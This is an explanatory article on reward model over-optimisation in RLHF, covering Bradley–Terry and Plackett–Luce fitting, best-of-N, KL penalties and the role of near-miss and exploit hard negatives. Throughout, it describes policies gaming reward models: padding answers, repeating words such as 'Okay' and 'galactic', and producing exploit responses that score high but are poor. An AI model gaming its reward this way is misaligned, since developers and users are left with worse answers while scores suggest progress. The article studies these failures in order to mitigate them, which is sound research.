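# Reward Model Over-optimisation and Hard Negatives in Human Preference Rankings

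## Reward models, rankings and hard negatives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good response but people can usually say which of two responses they prefer. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every response during training, so developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human comparisons. They then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. That score is an imperfect estimate of what people would prefer, so if training goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse.

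A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It learns little from a pair when the rejected response is obviously bad. A hard negative is a rejected response that is difficult for a reward model to score below the preferred one. Researchers have added hard negatives to training data in the hope of reducing over-optimisation when a language model is trained against the reward model.

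### From human rankings to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them. In the last step, the language model, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

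In the second step, people see one prompt with two or more responses and put the responses in order. An ordering of four responses contains six pairs. The Plackett–Luce model can handle a whole ranking, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of each preference. A response that narrowly lost then gets the same label as one that was gibberish. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep some of the missing information by adding a term for the strength of the preference, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

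The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the reward r. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

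Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the recorded preferences come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, which training tries to make small, is

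loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 1.31 at a margin of −1, where the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Pairs that the reward model already separates widely therefore add almost nothing to further learning, which is the basic reason for wanting harder ones.

The policy then trains against the finished reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, write down the problem that most such training methods try to solve:

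maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term penalises the trained policy for drifting from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the trained policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of zero, while each sampled response that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the average. The penalty is heaviest where the trained policy favours text that the starting policy rarely produced. The reward model's training data usually contains few comparisons of such text, so its scores there are the least reliable.

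The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. In the exact solution, each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, even if the reward model awarded that point by mistake. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead maximise the average score subject to a ceiling on KL divergence.

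### Best-of-N

There is a way of optimising against a reward model that involves no training of the policy at all. Best-of-N means drawing N responses from a policy and keeping the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay as they were, but the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and one can ask how far that distribution lies from the old one. The usual answer is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

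The formula follows from each response's percentile u in the reward model's ordering, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single random draw. The best of N draws has density N × u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N − 1) × log u, for the best response. Since log u then averages −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The divergence grows slowly with N and is only about 10 nats at N = 60,000, the largest value Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

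Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and can greatly overestimate the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing. The error comes from drawing the same response repeatedly. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is below 0.0005 nats for N = 16 and responses rarer than one in a million. The formula is therefore accurate enough for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no answers.

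KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-N does, both before response quality peaks and as it declines afterwards. A divergence of 10 nats therefore means a great deal of selection under best-of-N but rather little training under reinforcement learning.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

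All of this work uses two measures of quality. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training pushes up. The gold reward is whatever a study treats as the truth. For a deployed assistant, the natural gold reward is human judgement, which developers can only sample. In the formal model that Aouad and colleagues use, nobody observes the gold reward.

Collecting enough human labels for careful measurement costs too much for most experiments. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The proxies are deliberately smaller because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture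 fully. With this setup, researchers can easily get a gold score for any response at any point in training. However, the score they treat as "true quality" is the output of another neural network, which has its own faults that no human has checked.

The invented figures below follow one training run, with both scores set to zero at the start.

| Training step | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
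|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 15 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 24 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The best policy in the table is at step 200. Training beyond that step over-optimises the policy, so the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. A developer who watched only the proxy column would see steady progress and keep training.

Reward hacking, which is related to over-optimisation but separate from it, means raising the proxy reward through features that do not make the response better. It can begin well before the gold reward peaks. Between steps 100 and 200, the policy might be learning both to answer more accurately and to pad its answers, and the gold reward would still rise. The literature uses the terms loosely, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats them as synonyms. The distinction is useful because over-optimisation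 describes the proxy and gold reward curves, while reward hacking describes what the policy is doing.

Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that an over-optimised policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, even on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of what people prefer.

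Over-optimisation also occurs without artificial gold rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. With more optimisation, the summaries improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report the same rise and fall in two tasks, using outside benchmarks to estimate quality. In clinical counselling the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 after 200 training steps, and in creative writing it fell from 58.9 to 54.8, while the reward model's score kept rising. Some of the reward was coming from repeated words. About 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly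 every story contained the word "galactic".

### Near misses and exploit responses

Researchers use "hard negative" to mean two different things. The example here is the prompt "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" with four answers, whose scores are again invented.

| Answer | Content | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Air pressure falls with height, so water boils sooner; at 3,000 metres it boils near 90 °C | 2.0 | 1.5 |
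| Near miss | The same explanation in the same style, but with 75 °C as the figure | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Padded | Praise for the question, then three headed paragraphs on cooking at altitude that never mention pressure | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Obviously bad | A pancake recipe | −2.0 | −2.5 |

The second answer is a near miss, a rejected response whose true quality is close to that of the preferred one. The third, the padded answer, is an exploit response, a poor response that the reward model scores highly. When each is paired with the good answer, the loss is 0.02 for the recipe, 0.69 for the near miss and 1.10 for the padded answer, so both kinds of hard negative give the reward model a strong training signal.

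In most research that uses the term, a hard negative is something like the near miss. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, and its hard negatives are steps that look plausible but are invalid at that point. The researchers made them by taking a later step from the same solution and offering it too early. They avoided random steps from other problems, which are often too easy to reject because they have nothing to do with the context. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents, some negatives are top-scoring attempts that the researchers spoiled with a small edit, so that length or formatting can't be used to identify them. The risk of small edits is that a negative with nearly the same wording may still be much worse than the original. Deleting one "not" from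 medical advice, for example, may ruin the answer.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for exploit responses, which the reward model scores above an ordinary answer even though a measure of uncertainty indicates that they are unlike the training data and probably poor. It adds them to the training set as the rejected responses in new preference pairs.

Near misses and exploit responses are hard for different reasons. A near miss is hard because it is almost as good as the preferred response, which is true whichever reward model scores it. Human labellers struggle with it too. If the gold rewards in the table followed the Bradley–Terry model, about two in five labels would favour the wrong boiling point. An exploit response is hard only for a reward model with a particular flaw. People may recognise at once that the padded answer is worse, and a retrained reward model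 may also score it lower. Developers can write near misses in advance, but they need a reward model to attack before they can find exploit responses.

They may also protect against different failures. With the scores in the table, best-of-N over the four answers picks the padded one and loses 1.7 points of gold reward compared with the good answer. If training on near misses only lowers the reward model's score for the answer with the wrong temperature, best-of-N still picks the padded answer. If training on exploit responses instead brings the padded answer's score down to 0.3, the good answer and the near miss tie for first place, and choosing between them at random loses 0.2 points on average. This removes the larger loss, but the policy can still drift towards confident wrong figures because the reward model doesn't penalise them.

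A simple reward model might score an answer as one weight times its accuracy plus another weight times its length. The good answer and the near miss are equally long, so length cancels out of the margin between them, and training on that pair doesn't change the weight on length. Training on the pair with the padded answer lowers that weight directly. Real reward models share internal features across many judgements, so training on near misses might still make them rely more on content and less on surface features, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

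Early results are mixed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that the researchers' own search stopped finding successful attacks after two rounds of retraining. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on roughly 30,000 original examples plus about 15,000 pairs targeting the behaviours that an earlier policy had exploited. A new policy trained against it went through the same rise and fall, mostly through different behaviours. The results may differ because the first comes from a search for attacks and the second from a full training run.

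Adding such responses could prevent exploitation, delay it, or only shift it to a different flaw in the reward model. If it prevents exploitation, the gold reward should not decline however far the policy trains within the range tested. If it delays exploitation, the gold reward should peak at a higher KL divergence but still decline afterwards. If exploitation only shifts, the two curves may look much as they did before, and somebody has to read the responses to find out what has replaced the padding.

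## What theory says about learning from near misses

The Bradley–Terry loss already gives near misses more influence than easy pairs, before anyone decides to add more of them. If m is the reward margin, the derivative of the loss is

d(loss)/dm = −(1 − σ(m))

Each training step pushes the margin m up with a weight of 1 − σ(m), the probability that the reward model assigned to the opposite label. At a margin of 0.2 the weight is 0.45. At a margin of 4 it is 0.018, so one near miss counts for as much as 25 easy pairs. The training method Hard Preference Sampling puts extra weight on rejected responses that closely resemble the preferred one.

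### How much a noisy label is worth

The weight is high because the label was hard to predict, and people disagree about true near misses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true reward gap between two responses is 0.2, people choose the worse one 45% of the time. At a gap of 4, they choose it less than 2% of the time.

Suppose a reward model has already learned the correct gap of 0.2 between two responses. A label for the better response raises the margin with weight 0.45 and occurs 55% of the time. A label for the worse response lowers it with weight 0.55 and occurs 45% of the time. The two cancel on average, but each label still changes the reward model substantially. A high weight therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has more to learn from the pair.

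Settling which of the two responses is better takes many labels. With n labels, the share favouring the better response has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so a 95% interval extends 0.98/√n to either side. The expected share is 0.0498 above 0.5, and an interval centred there excludes 0.5 once n reaches roughly 390. Even with that many labels, the observed share will be too low to exclude 0.5 about half the time, and an 80% chance of excluding it requires nearly 800. For the pair with a gap of 4, six labels are enough if they all agree, which happens about 90% of the time.

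Developers normally collect one or a few labels for each of many pairs, rather than hundreds for one pair, and the reward model pools them through features that the pairs share. Labelling errors then average out if the near misses have something in common, such as wrong figures, but much less if each near miss is close for a different reason.

Near misses are better for measuring the size of a gap. Estimating a gap to within 0.2 either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 390 labels when the gap is 0.2 and about 5,400 when it is 4. At the larger gap nearly everyone agrees, and distinguishing 98.2% agreement (a gap of 4) from 98.5% (a gap of 4.2) takes thousands of labels.

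Only disagreement among labels shows how much better one response is than another. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that if people always chose the better response, however slight the difference, comparisons could leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C. The labels reveal that order, but they don't show whether B is almost as good as A or barely better than C. They therefore can't determine whether a policy that always produces B beats one that produces A half the time and C the other half. The KL-penalised objective also depends on the sizes of these differences, because it trades reward against drift.

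Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can remain undetermined when labels are noisy but nobody knows the function linking disagreement to reward. Converting 55% agreement into a reward gap of 0.2 relies entirely on the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Rankings of several responses

A ranking of similar responses is a natural source of near misses. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the reward of the response in first place, r₂ that of the second, and so on, the likelihood of the ranking is

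P(ranking) = product over j = 1, …, K of exp(r_j) / (exp(r_j) + exp(r_{j+1}) + … + exp(r_K))

With two responses, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. The four answers about boiling water had gold rewards of 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and −2.0. The probabilities of picking the best remaining answer at each step are 0.53, 0.77, 0.91 and 1, which multiply to give the correct ranking 37% of the time. The most common wrong ranking, at 27%, swaps the good answer with the near miss.

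A developer can fit the reward model to this likelihood directly, or break the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. OpenAI used pairs for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses both methods. Its formulas give these weights for the correct ranking of the four answers when the reward model's scores equal the gold rewards.

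| Pair | Gap | Weight when split into pairs | Weight in the direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, near miss | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Near miss, padded | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Good, padded | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Padded, recipe | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Near miss, recipe | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Good, recipe | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Only the pair in the top row is a near miss, but it carries about 45% of the total weight under either method. Responses that are adjacent in a ranking aren't always near misses. The padded answer and the recipe, for example, are adjacent but 2.3 points apart. Near misses become more common as labellers rank more responses of similar quality, because the gaps between responses shrink.

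The two methods count evidence differently. If someone ranks the good answer above the near miss, and the near miss above the padded answer, it follows that the good answer ranks above the padded one. Splitting the ranking into pairs counts this third comparison as a separate judgement, while fitting the full ranking directly does not.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge on the true reward, and that the direct fit has the smaller variance once the sample is large. In their simulations of 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, the direct fit had the smaller error as the sample grew, and its advantage was greater with nine responses. Their theory doesn't show which estimate is more accurate for small samples. Their error bound for the direct fit contains an extra factor that grows with the number of responses, and they attribute this factor to a loose proof.

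All of this assumes that people rank responses as the Plackett–Luce model describes. Wang and colleagues point out that under this model, pairs with no response in common are independent, so a ranking of four responses yields two independent comparisons. They doubt that this holds for people. If a list contained several copies of A and several of B, the same person would be unlikely to judge each copy independently.

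Picking near misses by their place in the ranking introduces a bias. A developer might keep only the first- and second-placed responses from each ranking, expecting them to be the closest in quality. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that responses A and B come first. Among the rankings where A and B take the top two places, the Plackett–Luce formula gives odds of (1 − p_B)/(1 − p_A) that A ranks ahead of B.

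In the example, the good answer is ahead of the near miss in 58% of such rankings, compared with 60% in a direct comparison. If the list also contained twenty more answers as good as the near miss, the figure would fall to 50.6%, and a reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss would score the two answers almost equally. The figure falls because an ordinary answer reaches the top two only in rankings where it did unusually well. Developers can avoid the bias by choosing the pairs before they see the ranking, or by fitting the whole ranking.

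### Coverage and pessimism

The convergence result holds only for differences that the comparisons test. Zhu and colleagues analyse a linear reward model, which scores a response with fixed features φ as θ·φ, so learning the reward means learning the weights θ. A comparison gives information about θ only through x, the difference between the two responses' features. Averaging x xᵀ over all comparisons gives a matrix Σ, which is large in directions that the comparisons test often and zero in directions they never test.

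The error in θ, weighted by Σ, shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. A feature that never differs within a pair contributes nothing to this error, however wrong its estimated weight is.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case where this ruins the policy. With invented names for its two features, the case has these four responses:

| Response | Invented source (worth −1) | Worked example (worth +0.1) | True reward |
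|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0.0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

D is the best response. All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, a near miss with a gap of 0.1. The other comparison is between B and C. C is one point better, but a labeller still chooses B 27% of the time. This is the only label that gives information about how much an invented source should lower a response's score. If the labeller chooses B, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the θ that makes the recorded labels most probable) gives invented sources a positive value. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then picks A or B, which are both at least one point worse than D.

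The average loss stays above 0.1 however many times people compare A with B. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, running each sample size 100 times. The estimation error fell as the theory predicts, but the policy didn't improve.

A pessimistic method succeeds on the same data. It takes all the values of θ that are plausible given the labels, scores each policy by the worst of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. For a single response in the linear model, this means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

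pessimistic score = θ̂·(φ − v) − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v))

Here θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and v holds the features of a reference response. The number f is a margin of error that shrinks as labels accumulate, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. With C as the reference, A and B get a large penalty because they contain an invented source, which only one comparison has tested. D gets a small penalty because it differs from C only in its worked example, which all the other comparisons have tested. The loss then falls towards zero as 1/√n.

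The square root in the formula measures coverage. The data cover a policy well when its responses differ from the reference mainly in ways that the comparisons have tested. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the estimation error times the square root, computed for the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

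Even though each compared two poor responses, the near misses in this example showed how much a worked example improves a response, which is the information needed to pick D. The problem was that nearly all the comparisons tested the same feature. If the near misses were all matched for length, a pessimistic method would still penalise unusually long responses, while maximum likelihood would estimate the weight on length from whatever other comparisons the dataset contains.

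Feature differences also qualify the earlier calculation that one near miss counts for 25 easy pairs. On average, a label carries σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) × x xᵀ of information about θ, where m is the true gap and x is the feature difference. For a near miss, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is close to its maximum of 0.25. But if the two responses differ in only one feature, a small gap also means a small x, and the information shrinks with the square of x.

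| True gap | Share of correct labels | Information about the feature's weight (in units of 1/θ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 0.28 |

By this measure the most informative gap is about 2.4, and even the easy pair, with a gap of 4, is as informative as 28 near misses. This is consistent with the earlier finding that near misses are better for measuring the size of a gap. After 390 labels, a gap of 0.2 is known to within 0.2, so it could be anywhere from zero to 0.4. The same number of labels measures a gap of 4 to within about 0.75, less than a fifth of its size, so they give a much better idea of what the feature is worth.

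On this theory, a pair of responses that differ a lot in several features whose effects nearly cancel is far more informative than a pair made by changing a few words that hardly matter. For example, an accurate but badly organised answer might be compared with a clear one that contains a slip. The pair is a near miss in quality, although the two texts look nothing alike. Because the feature difference x is large and people split almost evenly over which answer is better, the label gives a good deal of information about how much accuracy people will give up for clarity.

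These results don't fully apply to the reward models that developers use, whose features change during training. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, the error bound keeps a term that more data doesn't remove. The pessimistic calculation is also impractical for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near text that the data covers.

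The KL penalty is a rough substitute because it depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Adding near misses to the reward model's training data makes the reward model more reliable in some directions, but it does not change the penalty in any direction.

### How near misses change the reward

The analysis so far assumes that some set of rewards reproduces people's choices through the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce formula. If so, near misses only make the estimate more precise. Given enough labels, and enough different pairs to link all the responses, any mixture of easy and hard comparisons leads to the same reward gaps between responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the gaps can depend on the mixture when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

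They assume unlimited labels on pairs drawn from some sampling distribution π, and a reward model that is free to give each response any score. For each response y, the derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to y's score is

π(y) × (y's actual average win rate − y's predicted average win rate)

where both averages run over opponents drawn from π. At the best fit the derivative is zero, so the fitted rewards reproduce every response's average win rate. They need not reproduce the result of any particular pair.

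By the theorem, if the fitted rewards mispredict even one pair, fitting them under some other distribution over the same responses gives different rewards. The proof constructs such a distribution by halving the probability of every response except one member of the mispredicted pair, which receives the remaining probability. People's preferences stay the same, but the average win rates that the rewards must reproduce change.

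An invented example shows how a near miss can have this effect. G and H are good answers written in different styles, and people prefer H to G 55% of the time. N is a copy of G with one wrong figure. When people compare N with G, the error stands out, and they prefer G 90% of the time. When they compare N with H, which has a different layout, many miss the error, and people prefer H only 55% of the time.

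| Pair | People's actual choices | Prediction after training on G and H | Prediction after training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| H over G | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| G over N | 90% | – | 76% |
| H over N | 55% | – | 69% |

With only G and H, the reward model scores H 0.20 points above G. When N is added and all three pairs are equally common, it scores G 0.36 points above H. People's preferences between G and H are unchanged, but G's easy wins over N have raised its average win rate. Best-of-N sampling would now pick G over H.

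Whether this is an improvement depends on the gold reward. If the gold reward reflects how people choose between G and H, the near miss has made the reward model worse. If it reflects how often an answer beats the alternatives in the pool, G should score higher, because G wins 67.5% of its comparisons and H wins 55%.

People's preferences in this case are orderly, with H above G and G above N. Circular preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model even less well. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank three responses consistently, but in different orders. Two prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce that circle. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which human preferences were circular. Since reward models usually learn from the pooled labels of many people, some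 misfit is likely.

A reward model that is too small to represent people's preferences has a similar problem, even when those preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. It can't rank every pair correctly, and the mix of pairs in its training data affects which ones it gets wrong.

The theorem doesn't establish how much a given batch of near misses will change the reward, or in which direction. Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model that takes two responses together and estimates the chance that people prefer one to the other, instead of scoring each response separately. They then look for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. The preference model could learn all three percentages in the example, whichever pairs were most common in training.

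For a reward model that gives single scores, the theorem makes the results of any experiment that adds near misses harder to interpret. If over-optimisation falls, the reward model may have estimated the same reward more precisely, or it may have learned a different reward that happens to be harder to exploit. Higher accuracy on new near misses could result from either. Researchers can learn more by also testing the reward model on the kinds of pair it was trained on before the near misses were added. In the invented case, that test would show that the reward model now gets the choice between G and H wrong.

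## Why an accurate reward model can still be exploited

A policy can learn to give bad responses even when the reward model used to train it ranks nearly every test pair correctly. Test accuracy is an average over a fixed test set, but training changes how often the policy produces each response. Training most increases the frequency of the highest-scoring responses, including any that the reward model scored highly by mistake.

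### A rare response with the top score

This invented example has one prompt and four possible responses.

| Response | Share of the starting policy's output | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Fair | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 29.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.3% | −2 | 4 |

The reward model is exactly right about three responses and badly wrong about the fourth. Among pairs of different responses sampled from the starting policy, just under 1% include the exploit response, so the reward model ranks 99% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N against it gives these results:

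| N | Chance of picking the exploit response | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 4.7% | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 17% | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| 256 | 54% | 3.07 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3.90 | −1.80 |

The gold reward peaks at about N = 13. By then nearly every batch contains a good response, and drawing more samples mainly raises the chance of including the exploit response.

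Best-of-N sampling makes no response more than N times as likely as before, so the reward model's average error can grow by a factor of N at most. Low error on sampled responses therefore gives some protection at N = 4 and very little at N = 1,000. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. With β at 0.5, the best policy under the penalised objective produces the exploit response 37% of the time and has an average gold reward of 0.32, compared with 0.89 for the starting policy.

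Comparisons that the exploit response loses would correct its score more directly than near misses would, as with the padded answer about boiling water. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would already contain about ten such comparisons, which might be enough here. But with a real language model, the same 1% error rate could come from thousands of different faults, each appearing in the sample once or not at all.

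Regret is the gap in gold reward between a policy and the best available one. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that regret can stay high even when almost all the data come from pairs that cause no trouble. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which fit the policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model.

The example has three responses. The best has a reward of 1 and the worst has a reward of 0. On average, one of the n comparisons is between these two, and the rest compare the best response with the third. The chance that the data contain exactly one comparison of best and worst is at least 37%, and the labeller picks the worst in that comparison 27% of the time, so the probability of both is at least about 10%. When this happens, DPO makes the worst response as likely as the best, and the regret exceeds 0.15.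 This holds however large n is, because nearly all the extra comparisons are between the best response and the third.

The proof doesn't cover a separately trained reward model, but such a model can have the same weakness, as in the example from Zhu and colleagues, where one wrong label made invented sources look valuable. More comparisons of the poor response would help in both cases. With eleven labels instead of one, the chance that most of them favour the worst response falls from 27% to about 5%. Adding near-miss comparisons between other responses would leave it at 27%.

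### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the gold reward. Developers would not have to worry about how far they optimise such a proxy. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average gold reward.

In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy reward is one point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns two points instead of the kitchen's one but is worth only 2.5. Ignoring small differences in value can therefore be harmless, but only if they don't add up to more than a difference that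 the proxy counts.

The condition for a proxy to be unhackable is much stricter when policies can choose between responses at random. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average proxy reward of 1.5 and an average gold reward of 1. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. Switching from the mixture to the middle response raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, so this proxy is hackable despite its perfect accuracy.

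To rule out all such cases, the gaps between proxy rewards must be in exactly the same proportion as the gaps between gold rewards. The only exception is a reward that is the same for every policy, which is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from this exception, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the gold reward. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, including sets of only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies. For this reason, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition of unhackability as too restrictive.

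With a finite list of policies, a useful proxy can be unhackable without ranking them exactly as the gold reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding a condition. For a single prompt, the condition is that the policies' response probabilities must not all lie on one line. Two policies always lie on a line, and a proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the gold reward or reverses it. The finite case gives little reassurance about language models, because training can change their probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts.

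Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. In the example with three responses, neither best-of-N nor exact KL-penalised optimisation would make the harmful switch. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so it picks the same response as it would with the gold reward. As β falls, the KL-penalised policy's gold reward changes in proportion to the covariance between the two rewards. That covariance can't be negative when both rewards rank the responses identically, so the gold reward doesn't fall.

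Training on near misses could bring the middle response's score closer to 1, since they are good for measuring small gaps. Training on exploit responses could remove much larger reversals, like the one between −2 and 4 in the earlier example. Both would reduce the possible damage, but no finite set of noisy labels can make all the gaps exactly proportional.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How much a KL penalty helps depends partly on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

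Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³ under a heavy-tailed reward and e^(−t) under a light-tailed one. A policy raises the share of responses that score above t to 1/t, but keeps the relative frequencies the same among responses above t and among the rest.

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL cost with heavy tail (nats) | KL cost with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
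| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The average score rises by 1.3 to 1.5 points in every heavy-tailed case and by about 1 point in every light-tailed case. In the heavy-tailed cases, the KL divergence needed for this gain shrinks towards zero. There, raising the share of scores above 10,000 to 0.1% adds about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score on any heavy-tailed reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the gold reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can't raise it noticeably, so the policy gains enormous proxy reward with no improvement in quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the last row of the table, 9,999 out of 10,000 responses would be ordinary.

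A KL penalty protects against errors that are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. The factor exp(r/β) in the penalised solution splits into one factor for the gold reward and another for the error. When the gold reward and the error are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of gold rewards. The policy gets as much gold reward as it would from training on the gold reward with the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence.

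Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that weaker ones may not be enough. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling responses. Selecting for higher and higher scores then favours middling responses whose errors inflate their scores, and the gold reward stops growing.

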